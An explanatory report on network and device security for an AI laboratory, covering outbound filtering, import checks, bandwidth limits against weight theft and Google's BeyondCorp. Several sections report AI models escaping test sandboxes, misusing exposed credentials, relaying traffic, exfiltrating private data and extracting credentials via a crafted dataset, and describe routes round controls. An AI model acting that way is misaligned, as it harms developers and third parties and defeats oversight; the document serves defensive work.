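Limiting a virtual desktop to 5 megabits a second slows a thief only if the network has no faster route out. Outbound filtering closes the other routes. It is the main defence at the last step of the intrusion chain, but it also helps at earlier steps, because most malware has to contact its operator to deliver stolen keys or collect instructions.

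### How a filter decides

Data crosses a network in small blocks called packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and destination. A firewall checks those addresses against its rules and forwards or drops the packet. Under a deny-by-default policy, the firewall drops every packet that no rule permits. The alternative is to block only known bad addresses, which does not stop an attacker using a new server that is not yet on the list.

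Rules based only on IP addresses work poorly because large websites often change their addresses and share them with other sites. A laboratory can instead let workspaces connect only to a proxy, a server that opens outside connections for them. A download then takes four steps.

1. A program in the workspace asks the proxy for a website by name.
2. The proxy compares the name with its allowlist and refuses any name that isn't there.
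3. The proxy looks up the site's address itself. If it accepted an address from the program, malware could supply a permitted name with the address of an attacker's server.
4. The proxy opens the connection, passes the data back and records how much went each way.

DNS lookups need a separate rule because they can carry data out of a workspace. A DNS server that has no record of a name forwards the query until it reaches a server belonging to the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore read any data that malware places before the domain name in a lookup. The fake torchtriton package sent files out this way in 2022. Since the proxy looks up external names, the workspaces' DNS server can resolve internal names and forward nothing.

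Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can normally identify the site and the amount of data, but not the file or account. To check those, it has to decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, and every workspace must trust a certificate the laboratory installs. The proxy can then read every password that passes through it, and some programs fail to connect. A sensible compromise is to decrypt traffic only for permitted sites that accept uploads.

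A strict filter would have interrupted several of the 2026 package attacks when the malware tried to connect to an outside server. The keys stolen through LiteLLM in March went to a look-alike address, which might have fooled a person reading a log but would not have matched an exact allowlist. Each refused connection would also have alerted the security team. But the malware would still have run, and it could have used any keys it found to log in to other machines inside the network.

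### Rules for each kind of machine

A researcher's workspace needs a few websites, while a machine that holds weights may need none. The rules below would suit the notional laboratory.

| Machines | Permitted connections | Uploads to the outside |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' workspaces | The package mirror, and approved websites through the proxy | Only to the laboratory's own accounts |
| GPU cluster | Internal services and the laboratory's own cloud storage | Only to that storage |
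| Sandboxes (isolated environments) for untrusted or model-written code | The interface of the model under test | None |
| Machines that hold weights | The reviewed interfaces to the weights | Results only, within a volume limit |

The large developers describe similar rules. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it kept its allowlist short by using private links, which connect a network to a single cloud service without crossing the internet. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. It also asks outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations in sandboxes that can reach only the model's interface, and to keep the interface keys outside the sandbox.

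In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models, while running in another company's test environment, had gained access to real computer systems because someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and now wants testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. A laboratory can automate this check by having each new sandbox try to contact a forbidden site when it starts, and shutting the sandbox down if the attempt succeeds.

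### OpenAI's August 2026 rules

A correctly configured filter can also fail if another machine will make connections for an intruder. According to OpenAI's technical report on its July incident, a model that had broken out of its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, but the outbound controls blocked it. The model then got out through the package server, which had its own permitted connection.

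OpenAI announced stricter rules on 18 August. They are meant to stop an attacker who compromises one workload or supporting service from using that access alone to reach the internet or other internal networks. The technical report gives the details.

- Research clusters may connect only to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. The restriction also covers indirect paths through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links.
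- High-risk and untrusted workloads get no internet access, direct or indirect, apart from a service that supplies cached web pages for particular tasks. Other workloads need case-by-case approval to use the service, including for fetching live pages.
- Two separate layers enforce the limits on those high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. Further controls should prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.
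- Several independent systems watch for attempts to get around the rules, and for unusual volumes of data on approved connections.

If an attacker takes over the notional laboratory's package mirror, the sandbox's own firewall no longer helps, because the mirror is outside the sandbox. A second firewall at the edge of the cluster could still confine the mirror to the registries' download addresses, so the attacker would need another flaw to go further. The two firewalls have to be independent. If they share an administrator password or run the same software, a single theft or flaw could open both.

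OpenAI was still introducing the rules in August, and its account describes what the controls are designed to do. OpenAI applies the strictest rules to cybersecurity work and to its Astra models, which it thinks may be capable of serious attacks.

### Permitted sites that accept uploads

Attackers can send stolen data to many of the sites that researchers need. Anyone with a free account can upload files to a code host such as GitHub or to Hugging Face, the main public hub for models and datasets. An attacker can have malware upload files to such an account and collect them later without contacting the laboratory. The proxy's log would show only a connection to a site that researchers use every day.

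OpenAI's models did something similar on 26 May 2026, in a run that the company has not linked to the later intrusion at Hugging Face. The technical report says the models could read websites through a web cache. They found six Hugging Face login tokens exposed online and first used them to write to the site at 20:04 UTC. By 20:54 they had set up a relay program on Hugging Face's servers and used it to send a search to Google, so permission to visit one site also gave them a way to reach others.

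ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that in July a model entered at least four more services with exposed credentials and used them to relay and store data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models also copied private evaluation data hosted on Hugging Face into a public dataset there that month.

Restricting which accounts researchers can use, as well as which sites, closes much of this gap. Microsoft, Google and GitHub let a business customer's proxy add a label to each request, and the service then refuses accounts from outside the company. This works only if the proxy decrypts the traffic. Git connections over SSH can't carry the label, so the company has to block them and make researchers use Git over HTTPS. For cloud storage, the company can set a policy on a private link that allows access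 only to its own storage accounts.

If a site offers no such label, the proxy can remove login tokens from requests, which leaves researchers with anonymous access to public files. That would probably have stopped the writes in May, because they depended on other people's tokens. Malware could still use the laboratory's own account to make a private repository public, so the account's settings should forbid public repositories except through a reviewed release process.

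The proxy can also refuse uploads altogether. The rule takes some care to write, because Git sends data to the server during a download as well as an upload, and the proxy has to tell the two apart. Even a pure download request contains an address, and malware can write data into it. If each address has room for 1,500 bytes, stealing the notional laboratory's model takes

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,500 bytes ≈ 667 million requests.

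At ten requests a second, that takes just over two years, but a 10-kilobyte description of a training technique takes seven requests. Only stored copies of web pages avoid this leak, because reading one sends nothing outside.

### Importing a dataset or a model

If workspaces can't download freely, researchers need another way to get large files. Suppose a researcher at the notional laboratory wants an openly released model with 70 billion parameters.

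1. Request. The researcher names the repository and the exact version, and says what the model is for and which machines will use it.
2. Fetch. A separate machine downloads the files. It can reach the internet but has no access to the research network except a one-way path for handing files over. It records each file's hash and compares it with the one the publisher lists.
3. Check. A second machine, with no internet connection, confirms that each file really has the format its name suggests and searches for scripts. For a dataset, it also unpacks any archives within a size limit, and a person checks the licence and whether the data contains personal information.
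4. Store. The files go into internal storage that researchers can read but not change, with a record of their source, hashes and approver.
5. Release. The researcher gets access to the stored copy. A colleague who wants the same version for an approved purpose can use it immediately.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and downloads in about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. Waiting for a person to approve the download would usually take much longer. The laboratory could therefore automatically approve files from known publishers in formats that contain no code, and have people review everything else.

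The machine that checks imports needs protection too, because just opening a file can trigger an attack. In July, OpenAI's models uploaded a specially made dataset to Hugging Face, whose servers processed it and returned confidential information, including credentials. The checking machine should hold no credentials worth stealing, and the laboratory should delete it after each job.

RSE TRE Community's *Safety and security of Python and R package import into TREs*, a set of discussion notes, raises the possibility of restricting outgoing data from secure research environments so tightly that researchers could import anything without checks. The notes call this the best solution, if it is possible, because it causes researchers no friction. They add that a malicious user could write harmful code inside the environment even if imports were checked.

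That argument is stronger for a closed room with one dataset than for an AI developer's network. A hostile file that can't send anything out can still alter training code, delete results or spread to machines with more access. Unlimited imports would suit a disposable workspace for testing unfamiliar models, but a machine near the weights should accept only checked files. Those checks can still miss a model in a safe format that has learned to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in its instructions.

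### Model files that run code

Pickle checkpoints can contain code and safetensors checkpoints can't, because the two formats store a model differently.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and one kind of instruction makes Python call a named function with given values. An ordinary file might use this to rebuild a date or a table, but the file's author can name almost any function, including one that runs commands on the machine. Python follows the instructions while it loads the file, so a malicious command runs before the researcher's program can examine the data.

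A safetensors file has no place for such instructions. It contains the length of a header, the header, and then blocks of numbers. The header lists each block's name, number type, dimensions and position. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and doesn't call any functions chosen by the file's author. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loading program, but would have to find one first.

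| Format | Contents | Can loading it run the author's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including many .pt and .bin files | Instructions for rebuilding objects | Yes, by design |
| safetensors | A header and numbers | Only through a bug in the loading program |
| GGUF, common for running models on personal computers | Numbers, settings and often a template for formatting conversations | Through a bug, or if the program runs the template without restrictions |
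| Model repository with its own Python files | Numbers and programs | Yes, if the user allows it |

PyTorch has reduced the danger of pickle files. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, its loading function by default lets them call only a short list of functions. A researcher whose old checkpoint fails to load can turn this protection off with one setting, and online instructions may recommend doing so. The import process can instead convert pickle files to safetensors. Converting a file requires loading it, so this should happen on the disposable checking machine. A model that comes with its own Python files needs a code review, whatever format its weights are in.

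### Limits on volume

Even after these checks, some data has to leave, and an attacker may find a way to use the same connections. Because model weights are so large, limiting total outbound traffic makes them slower to steal. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such limits on the environments that hold its weights, which were among the security measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic called these bandwidth controls preliminary and more experimental than its other measures, many of which follow common practice.

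The limits are meant to make stealing the model weights so slow that someone notices. Anthropic expected to lower them over time until an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected. Security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The ASL-3 protections as a whole do not cover state hackers who specifically target Anthropic.

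The same calculation as for the virtual desktop gives the shortest possible transfer times for the notional laboratory's model.

| Limit on all outgoing traffic | Full model, 1 terabyte | Model shrunk tenfold, 100 gigabytes | Data that can leave in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 10.8 terabytes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 108 gigabytes |
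| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days | 10.8 gigabytes |

If the security team takes a day to notice a theft, a limit of 10 megabits per second lets a thief take a complete shrunken copy of the model, even though that limit looks safe for the full model. At 1 megabit per second, the thief would have about a ninth of the shrunken copy. The laboratory should therefore base its limit on how long it takes to detect and stop a transfer, and test that time with a harmless file of random numbers.

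Thieves can compress a model further than its owner would. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* points out that a compressed model normally has to run quickly, while a thief can accept a slow and expensive recovery afterwards. It concludes that thefts that would have taken months may become possible in days. It also recommends hiding a watermark in the weights, which could help the owner identify a stolen copy but wouldn't prevent the theft.

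#### Traffic that needs room

A bandwidth limit has to leave room for normal work, and an attacker can use whatever capacity is left over. Suppose legitimate traffic averages 4 megabits per second under a 10-megabit limit. The attacker can use the other 6 without slowing anyone down and copy out the full model in 15.4 days. A separate alarm on total daily traffic, set slightly above the usual amount, would expose the theft much sooner than the limit would.

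Some legitimate transfers, such as copying a model to a second data centre, backing up checkpoints or publishing an open model, may be as large as the theft of a model and need an exemption from the network limit. Copying the one-terabyte model takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but if someone forgets to close the exemption for a week, 75.6 terabytes could leave. Each exemption should specify one destination and a maximum number of bytes, and should expire automatically when the transfer finishes. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its next tasks. For rare transfers, staff could carry encrypted drives instead of changing the network limit.

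Servers that answer customers are harder to limit because their normal output is large. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes capping the total data these servers can upload, so that even an attacker who fully controlled them could not extract the weights. One commenter on the post thinks it reasonably likely that a company's normal output is about as large as its best model. Another imagines an attacker who hides 128 bytes in each user's session. At a billion sessions a month, a one-terabyte model would leak in about eight months, and one compressed to a tenth of that size in less than a month.

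Two later papers try to narrow that channel. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that text usually compresses much better than weights, so compressing a model's answers allows a tighter cap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates how likely it is that the claimed model honestly produced each piece of output, and uses this to bound how much data the traffic could hide. The method doesn't help if the model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. A research cluster with no customers avoids most of this problem and can have a much lower cap.

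Anthropic has since moved towards removing the outside connection for some systems. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built prototype isolated environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not focused on the physical security such a network would need, but it planned to put systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

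## Granting access according to the user's device

Device trust limits which machines can get into the laboratory's network by checking the user's laptop as well as the user's login. It matters most after credential theft, the third step of the intrusion chain, because a stolen password is of little use if the laboratory's systems accept it only from known machines.

The best-documented example is BeyondCorp, Google's system for controlling its employees' access to internal services. Google engineers described it in a series of papers between 2014 and 2018.

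### How BeyondCorp works

Many companies protect their office network with a firewall and let machines inside it reach most internal services. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) points out that an attacker who gets past the firewall then has fairly easy access to everything behind it. Google decided to stop privileging its office network and move its internal applications to the internet, so a laptop in the office would have no more access than the same laptop in a café.

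Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, describe the parts that replaced the trusted network.

- The device inventory has a record for every machine. It combines what software observes, such as the operating system version, with what staff enter, such as the machine's owner. Google's inventory drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day.
- A certificate identifies each machine. It works together with a private key stored on that machine.
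- The trust evaluator (Google's name for it is the Trust Inferer) uses the inventory to give each machine a trust level. A high level might require an encrypted disk and the latest security patches.
- Gateways stand in front of internal services. The main one, the access proxy, allows or refuses each request.

A certificate proves only which machine is connecting. Ladenheim and King explain in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (2019) that Google first gave certificates only to trusted machines, so the certificate also served as proof of trust. If such certificates last a year, a new security requirement can take a year to reach every laptop. With a trust level separate from the certificate, Google can change the requirement and re-evaluate all its machines immediately.

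The American standards agency NIST described the same approach in general terms in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). It advises organisations to grant access one session at a time, whatever network the request comes from, and to consider the state of the user's machine. NIST separates the component that decides on access from the one that enforces the decision, much as Google separates its rules from its proxy.

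### One request from a laptop to the cluster

Suppose the notional laboratory has copied Google's design, and a researcher connects to the GPU cluster over SSH on Monday morning.

1. A program on the laptop has already reported to the inventory that the disk is encrypted and the operating system is up to date. The trust evaluator has therefore given the laptop the highest level.
2. The researcher types the usual SSH command. A helper program on the laptop wraps the connection in encrypted web traffic and sends it to the access proxy.
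3. The laptop presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
4. The proxy confirms the researcher's login with the company's login service.
5. The proxy compares the laptop's trust level with the minimum for the cluster, and checks that the researcher belongs to a group with access.
6. The proxy opens the connection and logs the decision.

*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) says the wrapping in the second step is necessary because SSH can identify a user but has no built-in way to identify a machine.

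On Tuesday a fix comes out for a serious flaw in the laptop's operating system. The researcher ignores the reminders to install it. On Friday the grace period ends, and the trust evaluator lowers the laptop's level. The next SSH command fails at the fifth step, although the login, certificate and group membership haven't changed. An error message names the missing update, and the researcher installs it and restarts. Access returns once the inventory records the change. At Google, that usually takes less than a second, or several minutes when the inventory has to poll another system.

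How much access the researcher loses depends on which update the device is missing. At Google, a laptop that lacks minor patches may still open some business applications, while one that lacks a critical patch may reach only the services that repair it. Google can also skip the grace period. After a flaw was discovered in plugins shipped with its Chrome browser, Google took 30 minutes to apply a company-wide rule that sent outdated browsers to a page with update instructions.

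Connections that stay open are harder to control. Google's remote-desktop product contacts the proxy only at the start of a session, because sending all the screen images through it would add delay. A laptop that lost its trust level at noon might therefore keep a session it had opened that morning. The laboratory's gateways should close a laptop's open sessions as soon as its trust level falls.

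### Stolen passwords, stolen sessions and infected laptops

If an attacker uses a stolen password from their own machine, the proxy blocks the connection because the machine has no certificate from the laboratory. The proxy blocks it even if the attacker has tricked the researcher into approving a second login factor.

An attacker who steals a session token can skip the login. After a successful login, a website gives the browser this token in a cookie, a short text that the browser sends with every later request. Anyone who holds this text can act as the user, however strong the login was (Helme, 2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). Malware can copy cookies from the browser's files and memory. According to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), software alone cannot reliably prevent this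 on any operating system.

If the service is behind the access proxy, the attacker's machine also needs the laptop's certificate and private key. But if the laptop keeps that key in an ordinary file, the malware can copy it together with the cookie, and the attacker's machine can then pass for the laptop. Cittadini and colleagues therefore recommend secure hardware such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that signs messages with a key without releasing it.

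Malware on the researcher's own laptop, such as a malicious Python package, passes every check because it changes none of the properties that the trust evaluator examines. The certificate is genuine, the researcher has logged in, and the operating system is up to date. The malware cannot copy the key out of the TPM, but it may be able to get the chip to sign a request, as legitimate programs do. Helper programs can make this easier. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes one that supplies the laptop's certificate on behalf of simple command-line tools, and malware could try to connect through the same helper. The result resembles malware acting through an open remote session.

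Google knew about this danger, and *BeyondCorp* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018) says that advanced attackers try to reuse the trust a device already has. Google's security staff can remove trust from a machine that behaves maliciously, which cuts it off from internal services, but somebody has to notice the malware first. Stealing a training technique takes seconds, so even a fast response may come too late.

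Trust rules can also make an infection less likely. The two OpenAI devices that the TanStack malware reached in May 2026 still lacked the company's release-delay setting. A rule could have denied devices access to source code repositories until they had the setting, instead of letting them keep access throughout a gradual rollout.

### Device-bound sessions in browsers

Researchers also use outside websites, such as code hosts and email services, which the laboratory cannot put behind its own proxy. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a system that Google designed with Microsoft's help, can protect sessions on those sites.

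1. When the user logs in, the browser creates a pair of keys in the laptop's security chip and sends the public one to the website.
2. The website issues a cookie that expires soon.
3. To get the next cookie, the browser has to prove that it still has the private key.

An attacker who copies a cookie can't renew it on another device, so if a website's cookies last ten minutes, a stolen one works for ten minutes at most. But malware that remains on the laptop could keep sending the attacker new cookies. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft where Google has used DBSC, but they give no figure.

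Support for Device Bound Session Credentials varies by browser and operating system. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found that Chrome's source code enabled the feature by default only on Windows. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025, updated October 2026) covers the other main browsers. *Intent to Ship*, the Chrome developers' notice of the release, says support will "eventually" extend to all platforms.

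| Browser | State of support in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chrome on Windows | On by default |
| Chrome on macOS | Gradual rollout, which began with version 147 |
| Chrome on Linux | Planned, with no date |
| Microsoft Edge | Listed for version 147 |
| Firefox | None, and its developer Mozilla has taken a negative position |
| Safari | None announced |

Each website has to add support too. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that DBSC was on by default for users of its office applications in Chrome on Windows. Report URI, a web-security service, has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September 2026. Three weeks later, 67.7 per cent of its active sessions were bound to a device. Helme warns that Report URI's users are mostly developers and security professionals, whose choice of browsers is probably not typical.

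The other third had ordinary cookies. A browser without DBSC ignores the website's offer, and the user sees no difference. This makes DBSC easy to introduce, but it also means a laboratory can't assume its researchers are protected. The laboratory could refuse unbound sessions on its own sensitive services, but at present that would shut out everyone who uses Firefox, Safari or Linux.

Single sign-on leaves another gap. Many companies have employees log in once to a central service, which then opens sessions on other sites. Google is still developing a way to bind those sessions to the same device key as the central login, so a cookie from another site may work on any device even if the central login is bound.

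DBSC also protects only browser sessions, not the cloud keys, SSH keys and access tokens that most of the 2026 package malware searched for. The laboratory has to replace these credentials with short-lived workspace identities or put the services that accept them behind the access proxy.

### Hardware attestation on Linux

Malware with full control of a laptop can send a false report of the laptop's state. Hardware attestation provides stronger evidence. Smallstep's *Core Concepts* explains that the security chip contains permanent identifiers that the manufacturer can vouch for, so a server can identify the machine without relying on a serial number that any program could send.

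The chip can also provide evidence of how the machine started. Each stage of startup hashes the next stage and records the hash in the TPM before running that stage. The server sends a random number, and the TPM signs it together with the recorded hashes. The server then compares the recorded hashes with the expected ones. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an answer signed when the machine was healthy.

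Linux can do all of this, and open-source tools such as Keylime automate the comparison. But it is hard to know which hashes to expect, because many Linux distributions build some of the startup files on each machine, and researchers may install a different kernel version or a new GPU driver. Fifty Linux laptops could have fifty legitimate sets of hashes, all of which change with updates. The laboratory could avoid this by building a single signed startup image for all its Linux laptops, but researchers could no longer change that part of the system themselves.

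Startup hashes also can't detect a malicious package that a researcher installs later. Linux can hash files that programs open after startup, but people who write and install code all day would constantly produce unapproved hashes.

Other protections are weaker on Linux. King and colleagues noted in 2018 that it had no built-in means of preventing malware, unlike Google's own ChromeOS. Berkeley Lab's *Passkeys* says that Linux has no built-in store for passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys, so staff need either a physical security key or a password manager's browser extension. A physical key protects well against stolen passwords, but it works in any laptop, so it doesn't identify the machine.

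Many researchers want Linux mainly for running code, which they can do in an ephemeral workspace or on a virtual desktop. Their laptops can then run Windows, macOS or ChromeOS, where device checks are easier. Someone who needs Linux on the laptop itself could still use it, but the laptop would have a lower trust level.

### How Google moved its employees

BeyondCorp took many years. By 2018, King had been a lead engineer on it for seven years. Google avoided disrupting work by building the new office network alongside the old one and moving each laptop across when it was ready.

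Peck and colleagues describe how Google decided which laptops were ready to move to its new network. It sampled traffic on the old network to find services that would stop working on the new one. It also installed a simulator on employees' machines that logged every connection the new network would have blocked, without blocking it. An automatic process then moved machines to the new network if all their traffic was compatible. The simulator could also block the connections, so users could test the new rules and quickly switch them off again.

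Once most browser-based applications were behind the access proxy, Google used this process to move over half of its machines within a year. Later, Google moved whole sites by default and made exceptions for people whose jobs depended on incompatible tools. Employees with urgent work could use a web page to postpone their move.

Google gave each exception an owner and an expiry date that software enforced. It opened the new network to an incompatible service only if there was a definite plan to fix that service. King and colleagues add that if people keep renewing an exception, the control isn't working and needs a redesign.

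The move initially accounted for 0.8 per cent of the issues that Google's technical support handled, and later for 0.3 per cent. It caused 30 per cent fewer support issues than similar changes at the company. These figures suggest that few people got stuck, but they leave out anyone who lost time and didn't ask for help. Peck and colleagues roughly estimate that easier remote access saved more than the whole system cost. They don't show the calculation, or say how many staff worked on the project or how many exceptions there were.

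Before Google enforces a new trust rule, its engineers also track the rule's likely effect over 30-day periods to see how many employees would lose access. A faulty rule can lock out people whose laptops are healthy, so Ladenheim and King recommend an alarm that goes off when many machines lose trust at once.

### What a smaller laboratory cannot copy

Google built its own inventory and proxy and makes the Chrome browser, so it could change any part that caused problems. It had also preferred browser-based applications long before BeyondCorp, and these were the easiest to move to it. A laboratory of 200 researchers would have to buy most of the system. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2025) can help, since it documents 19 example systems built from commercial products.

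AI research also relies heavily on the kinds of connections that gave Google trouble, such as the shared storage that training clusters commonly use. Peck and colleagues found that shared network drives lacked adequate encryption and login checks, and Google had to move employees' home directories off them. The laboratory can keep a cluster's shared storage inside the cluster and never connect laptops to it directly.

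Small size makes the inventory much easier. McDonald and Harl (2019), in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, describe several hundred thousand machines, with duplicate serial numbers, typing errors and repaired laptops that no longer match their records. At the notional laboratory, someone could check every researcher's laptop by hand. At 15 minutes each, this takes

200 × 0.25 hours = 50 hours.

The inventory needs strong protection because anyone who can edit it can make their own machine look trusted. Cittadini and colleagues point out that an attacker who stole the key that signs certificates would still not gain access, since Google does not trust a new certificate until the machine is in its inventory. A laboratory should require two people to approve new entries. It also needs an emergency way to repair the proxy without going through it, as Google does.

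AI developers have published little about device trust. Google's BeyondCorp papers are the clearest example, but they predate its Gemini models and concern access to company applications, so they don't show how Google protects model weights today. OpenAI's 2024 description of its research clusters mentions extra verification for risky logins and detection of unusual ones. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its stronger security measures included allowing only approved programs to run on employees' machines.

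### Giving researchers more freedom on their laptops

Researchers find local restrictions like Anthropic's rule hard to tolerate. Device trust lets a laboratory apply the rule only to laptops that can reach something valuable. Google, for example, lets employees have more control over their machines if they accept less access to company data.

The notional laboratory could use three levels.

| Trust level | Conditions | What the researcher can install | What the laptop can reach |
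|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | None | Anything | Public websites |
| Basic | In the inventory, with a certificate, an encrypted disk and current updates | Anything | Email, ordinary documents, and disposable workspaces for public code and models |
| High | The basic conditions, a key in secure hardware, and startup attestation | Approved programs only | Training code, the GPU cluster, and virtual desktops near the weights |

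A researcher at the basic level can try a new editor or an obscure driver without asking anyone. If the software contains malware, the attacker gets that person's email and documents, which is still serious, but the proxy refuses the laptop's connections to the cluster. This makes the looser rules acceptable. If the laptops could still log in to the cluster, giving researchers administrator rights on them would only make the attacker's work easier, even if the laptops were fully up to date.

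The benefit depends on how many people can do their daily work at the basic level. Someone who tests models through a text interface might be able to, if the laboratory makes that interface available at the basic level. Someone who debugs training jobs all day needs the high level and would gain no freedom unless the laboratory provides a second laptop for experiments.

More levels would fit people's needs more closely but be harder to understand. Google started with four levels and cut them to three because employees couldn't work out which one they needed for the systems they used.

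Before moving a laptop up a level and giving it access to the cluster, the laboratory should erase it and reinstall the operating system, even if it passes the checks. A machine that has spent months at the basic level may contain malware that no check detects.

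## Measuring what the controls cost researchers

A researcher who keeps a second laptop for experiments loses a little time at every switch, and the mirror, the workspaces and the outbound filter cause similar small losses. A laboratory needs to know the total to judge which controls are worth having and to notice when people start working around them. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, argue that organisations still don't track how much effort security requires of their staff, and may take a lack of complaints as proof that everything is fine.

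### Seven measures

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from request to working environment | Start the clock when a researcher asks for a workspace and stop it when their own project runs | The platform may call a machine ready before its packages and data have loaded |
| Share of package requests served without a person | The mirror's log | Researchers stop asking for packages they expect the laboratory to refuse |
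| Waiting time for the other requests | Ticket times, given as the median and the slowest tenth | An average hides the few requests that took weeks |
| Remote typing delay | A test program types a letter and times the change on the screen | A test from the office misses people who work far away |
| Jobs that fail because of a blocked connection | Match the filter's refusals with failed jobs on the cluster | Many programs report a timeout and not a refusal |
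| Number and age of exceptions | A register of all exceptions | Old exceptions that nobody uses look like demand |
| Signs of bypass | Anonymous questions, and uploads from laptops to personal accounts | Work on a private machine leaves no trace in the laboratory's logs |

Some of the typing delay comes from distance alone. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip to a server 5,000 kilometres away adds at least 50 milliseconds to each keystroke.

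The laboratory should collect all seven for at least four weeks before a change and four weeks after. Even then, small differences could easily be due to chance. For example, if blocked connections cause 20 failed jobs a week before a change and 25 a week after it, the four-week totals are 80 and 100. If the failures are independent of each other, chance typically shifts the difference between two such totals by about 13 (the square root of 180), so a rise of 20 is weak evidence that the change did harm.

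Bypass is the hardest to measure. Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, studied a company that could detect unapproved software on its laptops but couldn't tell whether people used it for work or privately. A laboratory would probably learn more by asking researchers anonymously each quarter, for example, whether they have done any laboratory work in the past month on a machine or account it doesn't manage. People will answer honestly only if they believe nobody will try to identify them.

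### A weekly budget for 200 researchers

All the figures in this example are assumptions, which a real laboratory should replace with its own measurements. Researchers at the laboratory make 100 requests a week for packages not yet on the allowlist. The mirror automatically admits 90 of them because they meet fixed rules, such as a minimum age and no startup file. A reviewer spends half an hour on each of the other ten. The researcher waits eight working hours for an answer but loses only a quarter of that time, because they usually have other work to do.

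10 requests × 0.5 hours = 5 reviewer hours

10 requests × 8 hours × 0.25 = 20 researcher hours

Half an hour is realistic only if a program checks the dependencies, because a single request for vLLM adds at least 93 packages to the list.

| Source of cost | Assumptions for one week | Staff hours | Researcher hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New packages | As above | 5 | 20 |
| Starting workspaces | 1,000 starts, 2 minutes each | 0 | 33 |
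| Virtual desktops | 50 people for 20 hours each, working 2% more slowly | 0 | 20 |
| Blocked connections | 20 failed jobs, each taking an hour of the researcher's time and 15 minutes of staff time | 5 | 20 |
| Exports | 40 exports, two checkers for 15 minutes each, a 4-hour wait with a quarter lost | 20 | 40 |
| Exceptions | 10 requests, 30 minutes each, an 8-hour wait with a quarter lost | 5 | 20 |
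| Total | | 35 | 153 |

The use of two checkers is based on *Driver Projects* from DARE UK, a programme that funds improvements to British secure data environments. *Driver Projects* describes having two checkers as typical of those environments and says it can cause a bottleneck.

The controls take 153 of the 8,000 hours that 200 researchers work in a 40-hour week, or just under 2 per cent, plus most of one full-time job for the staff. More than half of the 153 hours depends on the guess that researchers waste a quarter of their waiting time. If they waste half of it, the researchers' loss rises to 233 hours.

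Researchers lose more time waiting for workspaces to start than waiting for package reviews, although they are more likely to complain about the reviews. Matching Stripe's ten-second starts would save the laboratory about 30 hours a week.

The budget leaves out computing time and the staff who build and run the systems. A job that reserves 64 GPUs and sits idle for ten hours after a blocked download wastes 640 GPU-hours, which may cost more than the hour someone spends finding the cause. Monitoring takes computing power too. OpenAI estimates that its new system for watching what models do uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

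#### If only half the requests pass automatically

With 50 requests a week going to a person, the same assumptions give

50 requests × 0.5 hours = 25 reviewer hours

50 requests × 8 hours × 0.25 = 100 researcher hours.

Researchers now lose 125 hours a week to package requests instead of 25, but this assumes that the wait stays at eight hours, which it may not. Suppose the laboratory has set aside 20 reviewer hours a week, enough for 40 requests. The queue then grows by ten requests a week. After eight weeks it holds 80, and a new request waits two weeks. Researchers would find another way to get packages long before then. If the share of requests handled automatically rose to 60 per cent, reviewers would have just enough time for the rest, but requests would still pile up in busy weeks.

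Better automatic rules are therefore worth more than faster reviewers. Laboratories could also share the work of vetting packages. At a workshop recorded by the RSE TRE Community, operators of secure data environments proposed a common allowlist so that they would not each have to vet the same packages, but they had not worked out how to handle new versions.

### Evidence from secure data environments

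Researchers who analyse health records and official statistics have worked under similar controls for years, and some have written down what it was like.

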